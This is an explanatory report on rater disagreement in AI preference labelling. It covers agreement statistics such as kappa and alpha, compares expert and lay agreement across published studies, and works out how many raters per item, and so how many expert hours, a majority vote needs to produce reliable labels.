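# How rater disagreement multiplies the expert hours needed for reliable labels

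## What is a preference label, and how is disagreement between raters measured?

A preference label records which of two AI answers to the same prompt is better. Companies that build language models collect many of these labels, from crowd workers for everyday prompts and from doctors, lawyers or programmers when judging the answers takes training. Two people who compare the same pair often choose differently, so a developer may have to pay for several opinions to get a reliable label, and expert hours are expensive. The number of opinions needed depends on how much the raters disagree.

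In an invented example, a user writes to a chatbot, "I haven't slept in weeks and I don't see the point of anything." Answer 1 only gives the number of a crisis line and urges the user to call it now. Answer 2 asks what has been happening and whether the user has thought about suicide, then offers the crisis line. Two psychiatrists read both answers. One picks answer 1 because safety comes first with a user who might be suicidal. The other picks answer 2 because a person who gets only a phone number may stop talking.

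In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to mental-health prompts, then interviewed the psychiatrists. One put safety first, another focused on keeping the patient engaged, and the third took a culturally informed view. They disagreed most on responses about suicide and self-harm.

In this report, the prompt with its two answers is an *item*, and each psychiatrist's verdict on it is a *judgment*. The *label* is the verdict the developer finally records, from one judgment or several combined. Developers usually combine judgments by majority vote, but there is no majority when only two psychiatrists judge an item and they disagree.

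Developers use labels for training and for testing. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, sets out the training route, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in four steps. People rank a model's outputs. Where several people ranked the same output, the developer combines their rankings. The developer then fits a reward model, which gives any answer a score, and finally tunes the language model towards answers that score higher. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early use of the method on text, fitted the scores so as to make the answer that people chose as probable as possible. With two answers, that probability depends only on the gap between their scores:

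P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score 1 − score 2))

Training on a preference label raises the reward model's score for the preferred answer relative to the other. If the training set includes both psychiatrists' conflicting labels, they push the scores in opposite directions. If it includes only one, the reward model learns the preference of whichever psychiatrist happened to receive the item.

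In testing, the labels serve as the answer key. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) collected 5,651 pairs of long AI-written reports, had three experts judge each pair, and used the majority vote as the label. They trained on 80 percent of the data and held back 10 percent for testing. Their best system matched the held-out labels 65.68 percent of the time. They treat the rate at which two experts agree with each other, 71.4 percent, as a practical upper bound. A model could exceed it, because the majority vote of three experts is steadier than one expert's judgment. Still, a score of 66 percent against these labels should be interpreted differently from the same score against labels without errors.

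### Agreement, kappa and alpha

*Agreement*, written A, is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Suppose two raters judge 100 items:

| | Rater Y picks answer 1 | Rater Y picks answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater X picks answer 1 | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Rater X picks answer 2 | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 35 + 35 items, so A is 70 percent. That sounds respectable until one notices that two people tossing coins would agree on 50. *Kappa* corrects for this. If C is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

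kappa = (A − C) / (1 − C)

Multiplying the two raters' shares for each verdict and adding the products gives C, which here is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Kappa is therefore 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.4, which means the raters' agreement is 40 percent of the way from chance to perfect.

When both raters pick each answer half the time, C is 0.5 and the formula simplifies to 2A − 1. Agreement of 60, 70 and 80 percent then gives a kappa of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Lv and colleagues report a kappa of 0.428 for the expert labels they collected, which matches the formula at 71.4 percent agreement (2 × 0.714 − 1 = 0.428).

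There is more than one kappa, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, explains when each applies. Cohen's kappa is for two fixed raters who both judge every item. Fleiss' kappa, the one in the previous paragraph, allows different people on different items as long as the number of judgments per item stays the same, and it computes chance from everyone's verdicts pooled together. *Krippendorff's alpha* also copes with missing judgments and with scales that have more than two steps. It starts from disagreement:

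alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Here are five items and three raters, with gaps:

| Item | Rater X | Rater Y | Rater Z | Pairs of judgments that differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | answer 1 | answer 1 | answer 1 | 0 of 3 |
| 2 | answer 1 | answer 1 | answer 2 | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | answer 2 | answer 2 | – | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | answer 2 | – | answer 2 | 0 of 1 |
| 5 | answer 1 | answer 2 | – | 1 of 1 |

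Observed disagreement is the average of the last column, with each item weighted by its number of judgments: (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1) / 12, or 0.333. Expected disagreement is the probability that two judgments drawn at random from all twelve, six for each answer, will differ, which is 2 × 6 × 6 / (12 × 11), or 0.545. Alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.545, or about 0.39.

Alpha can also fall below zero. Jafari and colleagues found an alpha of −0.203 on one of the factors their psychiatrists rated, which means that two psychiatrists' ratings of the same response differed more, on average, than two ratings picked at random from all the ratings. Carelessness alone would put alpha near zero. A clearly negative value requires a pattern of disagreement, such as one rater keeping to the top of the scale while another keeps to the bottom. These psychiatrists' ratings did differ consistently in one direction, by up to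 1.69 points out of five.

Caban cites Krippendorff's own guidance that alpha should be at least 0.80 for reliable conclusions and at least 0.667 for tentative ones. On a balanced two-way choice with many items, alpha and kappa are nearly equal, so those thresholds correspond to agreement of 90 and 83 percent. Agreement on preference data is usually between 60 and 80 percent, which is below both thresholds.

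### Why figures from different studies do not line up

Published agreement rates don't reliably show which task is hardest, because differences in how studies count agreement can be as large as the differences between tasks.

The way a researcher handles ties can change measured agreement even when the raters' judgments stay the same. Suppose two raters compare pairs of answers and may call a pair "about the same". On 100 items, they prefer the same answer 60 times, both call a tie 5 times, and prefer opposite answers 15 times. On the other 20, one calls a tie and the other picks a side. If a tie counts as a third verdict, agreement is 65 percent and kappa is about 0.43. If the researcher drops every item that either rater called a tie, agreement rises to 80 percent (60 of 75) and kappa to 0.60.

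Actual studies vary at least this much. Raters in *PARIKSHA* (2024) were told to choose "both are equal" only if necessary, which presumably kept ties rare. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues had annotators grade documents individually, used the grades to infer which of two search rankings each annotator favoured, and recorded a tie when the scores were within 0.005 of each other. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people made comparisons on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, then repeated them three days later. They chose the same side again in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons, with a move to the middle counted as a change of mind.

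Chance agreement also depends on the number of options. Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to pick the best of four texts, where random picking gives 25 percent agreement. Pairs of hired labelers agreed on 38 percent of items in one task and 46 percent in another, while the researchers agreed among themselves on about 61 percent. With chance agreement C at 0.25, 61 percent corresponds to a kappa of 0.48. A study with two balanced options would need 74 percent agreement to reach the same kappa. On graded scales, the result also depends on whether a near miss counts as a smaller disagreement. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), the alphas between human and model ratings range from 0.35 to 0.42 if every mismatch counts the same, and from 0.49 to 0.60 if the size of the gap counts.

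Agreement between raters can be measured in several ways. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators chose among four labels, and all three gave the same one on 70 items out of 100. They all differed on 5 items, and on the remaining 25 two of the three agreed, so one in three pairs matched. Counted by pairs, agreement was about 78 percent. Other studies compare raters with an older label. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), raters matched a dataset's original labels 59 percent of the time and had an alpha of 0.25 among themselves.

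Skew, where one verdict is much more common than the other, distorts agreement figures the most. *PairPref* (2026) reports an extreme case in which one annotator accepted all 200 pairs in a check and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5 percent of the time, but kappa was zero because two people who accept nearly everything will agree that often regardless of what they are rating. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) reports 95.57 percent agreement on one yes/no label, with an alpha of 0.101.

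HealthBench, a medical test set for AI models, is a less freakish example with much more data. Physicians judged whether an AI response met a written criterion, "met" or "not met". Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these judgments on 29,511 cases. The verdict was "met" 77.0 percent of the time, and the physicians split on 22.5 percent of cases. Since 94.1 percent of cases had exactly two graders, agreement is roughly 77.5 percent. Treating every case as a two-grader case, these rates imply the following:

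| Per 100 cases | Observed | By chance |
|---|---|---|
| Both "met" | 65.75 | 59.3 |
| One of each | 22.5 | 35.4 |
| Both "not met" | 11.75 | 5.3 |

Chance agreement is 0.77² + 0.23², or about 0.65, so kappa is only about 0.36. The formula 2A − 1 would give 0.55.

A dominant label can push kappa and alpha down even where raters nearly always match, so *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) sensibly reports raw agreement alongside them. In HealthBench, though, the low kappa reflects real disagreement. When one physician says "not met", the table implies that a second physician agrees in 11.75 of 23 cases, about half the time. If the purpose of the grading is to catch bad answers, this rate matters more than the overall agreement of 77.5 percent.

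Many studies give no corrected agreement figure. Caban found that 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents lacked one, but he chose the papers to cover known failings, so the share may be lower across the field.

### Agreeing and being right

All of these numbers measure *reliability*, which is whether raters give the same verdict. They don't measure *correctness*, which is whether the verdict is right, and raters can easily agree on a wrong one. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) points out that a rater who compares two long factual answers can miss the one false statement and fall back on writing style. Two raters who both do this can pick the same wrong answer. Ziegler and colleagues suspected something similar in their own data. Their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source text, and labelers preferred the result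 even to human-written summaries, perhaps because some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy.

The agreement rate between two raters limits how accurate they can be on average. If an item has one right answer and two raters split on it, exactly one of them is wrong. With 70 percent agreement, they split on 30 items in 100, which makes at least 30 errors in 200 judgments, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 85 percent. In general, the maximum is (1 + A)/2, where A is the agreement rate as a fraction. Agreement does not set a minimum accuracy, because two raters who agree on every item could both be wrong every time. Estimating accuracy from agreement requires an assumption about how the raters' mistakes are related.

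The ceiling also depends on there being a right answer. Coyne notes that developers compare raters' labels either with the developers' own labels or with each other, and that agreement between raters is a fair test only if there is a standard they should all reach. If the raters are there to represent what a varied public prefers, their disagreement is part of the result. The two psychiatrists at the start may be another such case. Neither has made a mistake, and the task doesn't specify which clinical philosophy to follow. An item like that is *ambiguous*, and a third psychiatrist would break the tie without showing that either of the first two was wrong.

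### From disagreement to hours

Disagreement turns into cost through a simple identity:

total hours = items × hours per judgment × hour multiplier

The *hour multiplier* is the expert time spent per recorded label, including time spent discussing disagreements, divided by the time one judgment takes. If each judgment takes twenty minutes, judging 5,000 items once takes about 1,667 hours, a multiplier of 1. With three judgments per item, the work takes 5,000 hours and the multiplier is 3.

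Work that never reaches the dataset also adds to the hours needed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* collected 972 judgments and kept 821, after removing incomplete pairs, failed attention checks and other odd behaviour. If a discarded judgment takes as long as a good one, this multiplied the time per usable judgment by 1.18, before any second ratings. Ziegler and colleagues warn that in a short project the quality-control questions can easily outnumber the labels. HealthBench averages 2.06 judgments per case, and most of the cases where its physicians disagreed have one judgment on each side, so there is no majority to record.

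## How often do raters agree, and do experts agree more than others?

When two people choose the better of two AI answers, they pick the same one about seven times in ten. Hired labelers agree at that rate on summaries of Reddit posts, and professionals agree about as often on work from their own occupation. The professionals judged much harder material, so we can't tell from these similar rates whether expertise increases agreement.

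### Early preference data

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to summarize Reddit posts. Their dataset holds 64,832 comparisons between two summaries of the same post. Hired labelers made most of them, after paid training in which the researchers explained some of their own choices. Labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post, then compared the two on a nine-point confidence scale. Most comparisons went to a single labeler, but to measure agreement, the researchers drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's comparisons from a shared pool and sometimes judged comparisons themselves.

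The team counted only which summary each person preferred, and when comparing labelers with researchers, it left out items on which either was indifferent. Labelers agreed with each other 72 percent of the time. On a subset of summaries from one model, researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time and with labelers 77 percent, with standard errors of 4 and 2 points. That 4-point gap is within the noise, and researchers probably don't agree more with labelers than with each other. The team also kept only labelers who matched the researchers often enough in training, which raises the 77 percent figure.

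The difficulty of the comparison affected agreement more than who was judging. Researchers agreed with each other on about 65 percent of the hardest comparisons, which were between two summaries from the same fully trained model. They agreed on about 80 percent of the easiest, which were between a weaker model's summary and one written by a person. Agreement reached about 95 percent on comparisons the researchers had discussed, but those judgments were no longer independent.

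OpenAI's next project produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 72.6 percent agreement among the labelers who produced the training data, all of whom had passed a screening test. A second group from the same vendors took no test and agreed 77.3 percent of the time. The stated margins are 1.5 and 1.3 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the screening apparently didn't improve agreement.

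*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions with answers from six models. Its 58 raters, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes and could call a tie. On the first turn, two raters agreed 63 percent of the time counting ties as a third verdict, and 81 percent excluding ties. On the second turn, they agreed 67 and 82 percent of the time.

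The vote counts show where the 18 points come from. The first-turn figures rest on 721 votes with ties and 479 without. If each of these is a pair of raters on one item, the pairs divide roughly as follows:

| Verdicts of two raters on the same item | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 54% |
| Both call a tie | 9% |
| One calls a tie, the other picks a winner | 24% |
| Opposite winners | 13% |

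Raters pick opposite winners in only about one pair in eight. Most of the 37 percent disagreement comes from one rater picking a winner where the other saw a tie. A third way to count agreement gives half credit in those cases. By that rule, the same judgments would show 75 percent agreement.

Agreement is similar in other datasets with student or lay raters. *HREF* (2024) collected four judgments on each pair of answers from native English speakers with at least a bachelor's degree. Agreement between each rater and the rest was 67.0 percent overall and ranged from 59.5 to 74.3 percent across 11 kinds of task. In *RMB* (2024), students agreed 70 percent of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86 percent on which was less harmful.

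### Professionals and other experts

The broadest test with professionals is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025). Its tasks come from 44 occupations and would each take an experienced person seven hours on average. Graders from the relevant occupation received a request, its reference files and unlabeled pieces of finished work to rank, some from AI models and some from human professionals. Each comparison took over an hour.

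Two graders of the same model output agreed 70.8 percent of the time, a figure usually rounded to 71. This is the half-credit kind of agreement. Each grader's verdict becomes a score H of 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was, and 0.5 for a tie, and then

agreement = average of (1 − |H₁ − H₂|)

A tie against a win therefore counts as half an agreement. The share of identical verdicts could be anywhere from 41.6 percent, if every mismatch involved a tie, to the full 70.8 percent, if no grader ever called a tie. The most comparable MT-Bench figure is the 75 percent from the half-credit count, so GDPval's professionals agreed slightly less than graduate students did on chatbot answers. Two graders who chose among the three outcomes at random with equal probability would score 56 percent by this rule.

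In MultiPref, two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, using a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts on an item gave different verdicts 50.1 percent of the time. If the three possible verdicts (either answer or a tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be about 33 percent, and the experts' 49.9 percent agreement would give a kappa of 0.25. Since one answer position won 1.78 times as often as the other, chance agreement is probably higher and kappa lower.

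*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.268 across all four MultiPref raters, using a version that penalises large gaps more than small ones. For HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five raters each, the kappa was 0.389. Raters preferred different answers on 39 percent of MultiPref items and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 items, excluding mild cases where everyone had called a tie or expressed only a slight preference. These percentages are not disagreement rates between two raters, because an item counts if any two of its raters disagree, and four raters form six pairs.

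Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, found much lower agreement on scientific research reports than the 71.4 percent that Lv and colleagues found. They hired five people with graduate degrees, four in computer science and one in mathematics, to rank reports from six AI systems in groups of three. The rankings yielded 600 pairs, each with two judgments. Agreement was 55.0 percent when ties counted as a separate verdict.

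Hwang and colleagues also report that agreement rises to 82.9 percent with half credit for pairs where one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. But half credit could raise agreement to at most 77.5 percent, even if all of the remaining 45 percent of pairs were of this kind. Full credit would explain the reported number. In that case, the experts picked opposite winners on about 17 percent of pairs, and half credit would give 69 percent agreement, close to GDPval's figure.

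Hwang and colleagues also collected agreement rates from other tests of research reports, including 68 percent for OpenScholar, 68.4 percent for DeepResearch Bench and 84 percent for ResearchQA. They attribute their lower rate partly to ties and partly to their choice of systems, several of which were about equally good. When they kept only a strong, a middling and a weak system, agreement rose substantially.

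Experts might agree more on a narrow question than on a broad one, such as which answer they prefer. Redpine, a company that sells AI models access to scientific papers, tested a narrow question on its own product in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026). Three biomedical experts with PhD-level training read AI answers to clinical questions and marked whether each answer stated, contradicted or didn't address each of two to four required claims. All three experts judged every claim in the core sample, which had 22 questions with two answers each, or 154 claims.

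Krippendorff's alpha was 0.53 when experts judged whether an answer stated a claim. That corresponds to 82 percent agreement if they marked about three quarters of the claims as stated, roughly the share that an AI judge found across the full question set. Dorm and Vesterbacka had set an alpha of 0.80 in advance as the minimum for using the experts to certify the AI judge, so they declined to certify it.

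Alpha was 0.75 for sepsis, 0.52 for cardiology, 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology. The immunology figure is weak evidence that immunologists can't agree, because it rests on 16 claims and a few changed verdicts would change it substantially. The experts had earlier checked questions only in their own fields, but here they all judged claims from every field. Some of the spread may come from experts judging claims outside their specialty.

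Two other studies asked for judgments of taste. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people compared arguments for persuasiveness and agreed 56.0 percent of the time, with an alpha of 0.118. In *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (2026), three experts on each of four online communities compared replies for relevance and for whether they sounded like the community. Agreement on the 200 examples was moderate. In *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025), three PhD students with research interests in computer science compared 300 pairs of Chinese answers and had a higher pairwise agreement of 76.7 to 80.0 percent, even with ties as a third option.

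The main figures side by side:

| Source | Raters and material | Items | Ties | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Trained labelers, summaries | Shared part of 64,832 | Left out | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers, summaries | Subset from one model | Left out | 73% |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Screened labelers; unscreened labelers | – | – | 72.6%; 77.3% |
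| *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* | Mostly graduate students, first-turn chatbot answers | 721 votes; 479 votes | Third verdict; left out | 63%; 81% |
| *RMB* | Students, helpfulness; harmlessness | – | – | 70%; 86% |
| Jin and colleagues | PhD students, Chinese answers | 300 | Third verdict | 77–80% |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | Professionals, work from their occupation | 208 tasks | Half credit | 70.8% |
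| Lv and colleagues | Experts, research reports | 5,651 | – | 71.4% |
| Jha | Screened experts, chatbot answers | 10,461 | Third verdict | 49.9% |
| Hwang and colleagues | Experts, research reports | 600 | Third verdict | 55.0% |
| *STATe-of-Thoughts* | Lay raters, persuasive arguments | – | – | 56.0% |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Physicians, "met" or "not met" | 29,511 | No tie option | About 77.5% |
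| Dorm and Vesterbacka | Biomedical experts, claim stated or not | 154 | No tie option | Alpha 0.53 |

### Does expertise raise agreement?

Comparing rows of the table won't show whether experts agree with each other more than lay raters do, because hardly any two rows use the same items. A fair test would have at least two experts and two lay raters rate every item.

MultiPref has that design. Jha gives no agreement rate for the crowd workers, but other figures in the paper suggest a likely upper limit. The two experts agreed with each other on 49.9 percent of items. On 27.6 percent of items, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. So where the experts agreed, the crowd workers also agreed 55 percent of the time (27.6/49.9). Items that split the experts are presumably no easier for crowd workers, so the crowd workers' overall agreement rate would be at most 55 percent.

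The crowd workers' overall agreement rate was below 55 percent, but how far below depends on how often they agreed on the items that split the experts. If they agreed on 45 percent of those items, their overall rate was 50 percent, the same as the experts'. If they agreed on 35 percent, it was 45 percent, 5 points below the experts'. The data are compatible with experts agreeing modestly more often than crowd workers or no more often. The MultiPref experts were themselves crowd workers who had passed a screening, so the two groups differed less than, say, oncologists and the general public.

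The summarization study supports the same conclusion. The researchers had written the instructions and decided what a good summary was, so they were as expert as anyone could be at that task, yet they agreed with each other no more often than the labelers did.

Item difficulty has a larger and better-documented effect. The same researchers' agreement rose from 65 percent on the hardest comparisons to 80 percent on the easiest. Patwardhan and colleagues found that graders agreed more about the work of weaker models, which is easier to tell from a professional's. In MT-Bench, excluding ties, agreement between human raters and GPT-4 rose from 70 percent to nearly 100 percent as the gap in win rate between the two models being compared widened.

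In some datasets, raters do not agree more when the gap in quality is larger. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, agreement was 58.4 percent on pairs with a small gap in persuasiveness, 51.5 percent on medium gaps and 58.3 percent on large ones. But an AI judge estimated those gaps, and its choices correlated only moderately with people's, so a "large" gap may not have looked large to the raters. In MultiPref, expert and crowd majorities differed about equally often whether the two models were close in quality or far apart. That gap is based on the models' overall records, so it may not match the difference in quality between two particular answers.

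If hard items lower agreement, experts could have ordinary-looking agreement rates and still agree more often than lay raters would on the same items. In the GDPval study, professional graders agreed 70.8 percent of the time. If lay raters would agree only 60 percent of the time on the same tasks, expertise would raise agreement by about 11 percentage points. The study used only professionals as graders, so the size of that benefit is unknown.

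Some weak evidence suggests the opposite, that deeper knowledge makes people's standards more individual. Hwang and colleagues compared an AI judge with experts at two depths of knowledge. The judge's overall scores matched the experts' preferences 65.0 percent of the time when the experts chose existing questions from around their own field, and 57.3 percent when they wrote questions on topics they knew intimately. But these figures come from 60 and 75 pairs, so sampling error alone could produce the gap, and the second round also used different questions and replaced one of the six systems. The figures also measure agreement with the AI judge, and two specialists might agree with each other while both differ from it.

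Agreement probably depends more on what experts have to decide than on their credentials. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three domain experts coded the steps in AI systems' scientific reasoning and agreed 92.6 percent of the time on a sample of 25 reasoning traces. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.853, but this variant of kappa assumes 50 percent agreement by chance, which is too low when verdicts are as lopsided as these were. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two clinically trained raters scored emotional-support replies and reached a weighted kappa of 0.80 (95 percent interval 0.58 to 0.90) on how far a reply soothed the user. The psychiatrists in the previous section also rated replies about mental health, and on one factor their alpha was below zero.

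A fixed procedure can produce high agreement without specialists. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, three annotators compared reasoning paths on four set criteria, and each pair reached a kappa between 0.67 and 0.77. These values are higher than any kappa in this section for experts giving an overall preference, except the 0.87 that Hwang and colleagues cite for the DeepResearchGym benchmark.

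On this evidence, a developer shouldn't plan on fewer judgments per item just because the raters are experts. The better reason to hire experts is that they can catch errors others would miss, which agreement doesn't measure.

### Where the 60 to 80 percent rule holds

The rule describes overall preferences between two answers well when ties are rare or left out. It fits the labelers and researchers in the summarization study and the experts who compared research reports for Lv and colleagues. It also fits GDPval, after allowing for its half credit. Jin and colleagues cite a similar range, 60 to 75 percent, and note that their own raters exceeded it. This may be partly because they started with answers from 65 models of very different sizes and picked five dissimilar answers per prompt, which probably left fewer close calls.

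The rule misleads most often because of ties. The same MT-Bench votes give 63 percent agreement with ties counted, which is inside the range, and 81 percent without them, which is just outside it. MultiPref's 49.9 percent and the 55.0 percent from Hwang and colleagues both come from counting a tie as a separate verdict, so they only appear to break the rule. Putting 49.9 percent into a formula for two-way choices would wrongly suggest that the experts were guessing.

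Agreement can also fall outside the range depending on what raters are asked to judge. Raters agreed 56.0 percent of the time on persuasiveness and 86 percent on harmlessness. For persuasiveness, the alpha of 0.118 is almost exactly the 0.12 given by the two-way formula from the previous section (2 × 0.56 − 1), so the low rate reflects a real lack of consensus.

Published datasets can show more agreement than the raters actually had. Zhang and colleagues note that the standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out items with high disagreement, which they had to restore in order to study them. A developer who estimates agreement from the cleaned version will underestimate how often new raters will disagree.

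Even a correct average agreement rate can be a poor guide to individual items. If raters agree on 94 percent of the easy half of a dataset and 50 percent of the hard half, overall agreement is 72 percent, the same as in the summarization study. Extra judgments add little on the easy half, and a majority may not mean anything on the hard half. The mix of easy and hard items also changes as models improve. GDPval's 70.8 percent agreement comes from models from 2025 and earlier, and agreement was already lower for the stronger ones.

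The practical alternative to the rule is a fairly large pilot in which two raters judge the same items independently. With 100 items and true agreement of 70 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 9 points, so measured agreement could plausibly fall anywhere from 61 to 79 percent. That is almost the whole range the rule already gave. With 400 items, the margin falls to about 4.5 points.

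## How many independent judgments does one item need?

Suppose two raters agree on 70 percent of items, leaving ties aside. If raters are equally accurate and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote of 5 raters gets at least 95 percent of labels right, and a vote of 11 gets at least 99 percent right. At 60 percent agreement, the same targets take 13 and 25 raters.

We first convert the agreement rate into the accuracy of a single rater, then calculate how often a majority of such raters is right.

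### From agreement to accuracy

Let p be *rater accuracy*, the probability that one rater's verdict is the right one. On a two-way choice, two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the first happens with probability p × p and the second with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), so

A = p² + (1 − p)²

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives 2p² − 2p + 1. Doubling both sides and subtracting 1 leaves a perfect square:

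2A − 1 = 4p² − 4p + 1 = (2p − 1)²

Taking the square root and solving for p gives the conversion:

p = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

| Agreement between two raters | Accuracy of one rater |
|---|---|
| 60% | 72.4% |
| 70% | 81.6% |
| 80% | 88.7% |
| 90% | 94.7% |

At 70 percent agreement, two raters are both right on 66.6 items in 100, both wrong on 3.4, and split on the other 30. Their accuracy is below the 85 percent ceiling given by (1 + A)/2 because raters can reach that ceiling only if they are never both wrong on the same item.

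On a balanced two-way choice, kappa equals 2A − 1, where A is the rate at which two raters agree, so accuracy is (1 + √kappa)/2. Raters who are right 82 percent of the time would be expected to have a kappa of only about 0.4.

The agreement rate has to exclude ties. Otherwise, the formula can require the square root of a negative number, as it would with MultiPref's 49.9 percent.

The equation has a second solution, in which raters are right only 18.4 percent of the time. They would also agree with each other on 70 percent of items, because they would usually be wrong together. Karger, Oh and Shah (2013), in *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems*, rule this out by assuming that raters are right more often than wrong on average. They point out that this is true by definition if the right answer is defined as whatever most of the crowd would say. In that case, p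 measures how well one rater predicts the crowd's majority answer, which could still be wrong.

### From one rater to a majority

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the basic result about majorities in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) describes his theorem for voters who choose between two options, one of them correct. Each voter is right with the same probability p, independently of the others. If p is above one half, the probability that the majority is right rises with each larger odd number of voters and approaches 1. If p is below one half, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right.

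Karger and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, which of two colours was closer to a third. They used a standard measure of perceived colour distance to determine the right answers. With 210 responses to each of ten comparisons, the majority was right on all ten, although the individual workers were not especially good. From a second experiment with 28 workers and 50 comparisons, the researchers estimated a crowd quality that corresponds to about 59 percent agreement and 71 percent accuracy, if all the workers were equally skilled.

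Nobody can afford 210 experts per item, so it matters how fast accuracy rises. For an odd number n of raters, the binomial formula gives the answer:

P(majority right) = sum, for k from (n + 1)/2 to n, of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here k is the number of raters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters from n. With three raters and 70 percent agreement, all three are right with probability 0.816³, or 0.544. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.816² × 0.184, or 0.367. The majority is therefore right 91.1 percent of the time.

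| Raters per item | Labels right at 60% agreement | At 70% | At 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.4% | 81.6% | 88.7% |
| 3 | 81.3% | 91.1% | 96.5% |
| 5 | 86.7% | 95.4% | 98.8% |
| 7 | 90.2% | 97.5% | 99.6% |
| 9 | 92.8% | 98.6% | 99.8% |
| 11 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 99.9% |

The table leaves out even numbers because an even number of raters is no more accurate than one fewer. With two raters and a coin toss to break ties, the label is right with probability p² + p(1 − p) = p, the same as with one rater. The second judgment shows which items the raters disagree on, but it takes a third to make the labels more accurate.

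Turning the question round gives the smallest odd number of raters that reaches each target:

| Agreement between two raters | 95% of labels right | 99% right | 99.9% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 80% | 3 | 7 | 11 |
| 70% | 5 | 11 | 19 |
| 60% | 13 | 25 | 43 |

If every item gets the same number of raters and nobody spends time on discussion, each number in this table is also the multiplier for expert hours. A GDPval comparison took over an hour, so eleven graders would spend more than eleven hours in total on a single label. A developer can lower the average hours per item by not adding more raters when the first few agree.

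Three raters per item is a common choice. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a test of whether an AI judge can replace human annotators, uses three annotations per item in its main experiments and tries five, seven and ten on six datasets where people agree less. Lv and colleagues also used three experts per pair of research reports. At their 71.4 percent agreement, the model implies that about 92 percent of the majority labels are right, compared with 83 percent for a single expert, so about one in twelve entries in the answer key would still be wrong.

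### Why low agreement is so expensive

Each row of the last table shows how many more raters a stricter target requires. Each extra pair of raters removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining errors. As the panel grows, the fraction that remains after adding a pair approaches 4p(1 − p), which equals 2(1 − A). This limit is 0.8 at 60 percent agreement, 0.6 at 70 percent and 0.4 at 80 percent. At 70 percent agreement, going from 17 raters to 19 cuts the share of wrong labels from 0.138 to 0.079 percent, so 57 percent of the errors remain.

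Each added rater cuts the error rate by a constant fraction, so the number of raters needed grows with the logarithm of the reduction in error. Cutting errors tenfold, from 99 to 99.9 percent correct, takes 4 more raters at 80 percent agreement, 8 more at 70 percent and 18 more at 60 percent. Another tenfold cut would take about as many again.

Reading down a column shows how the number of raters needed rises as agreement falls. As agreement approaches 50 percent, the surviving fraction approaches 1, so another pair of raters removes almost no errors. The number of raters needed grows roughly as 1/(2A − 1), which is 1.7 at 80 percent agreement, 2.5 at 70 percent and 5 at 60 percent. By this rule, 60 percent agreement should take three times as many raters as 80 percent, but the exact numbers are 3.6 to 4.3 times as high.

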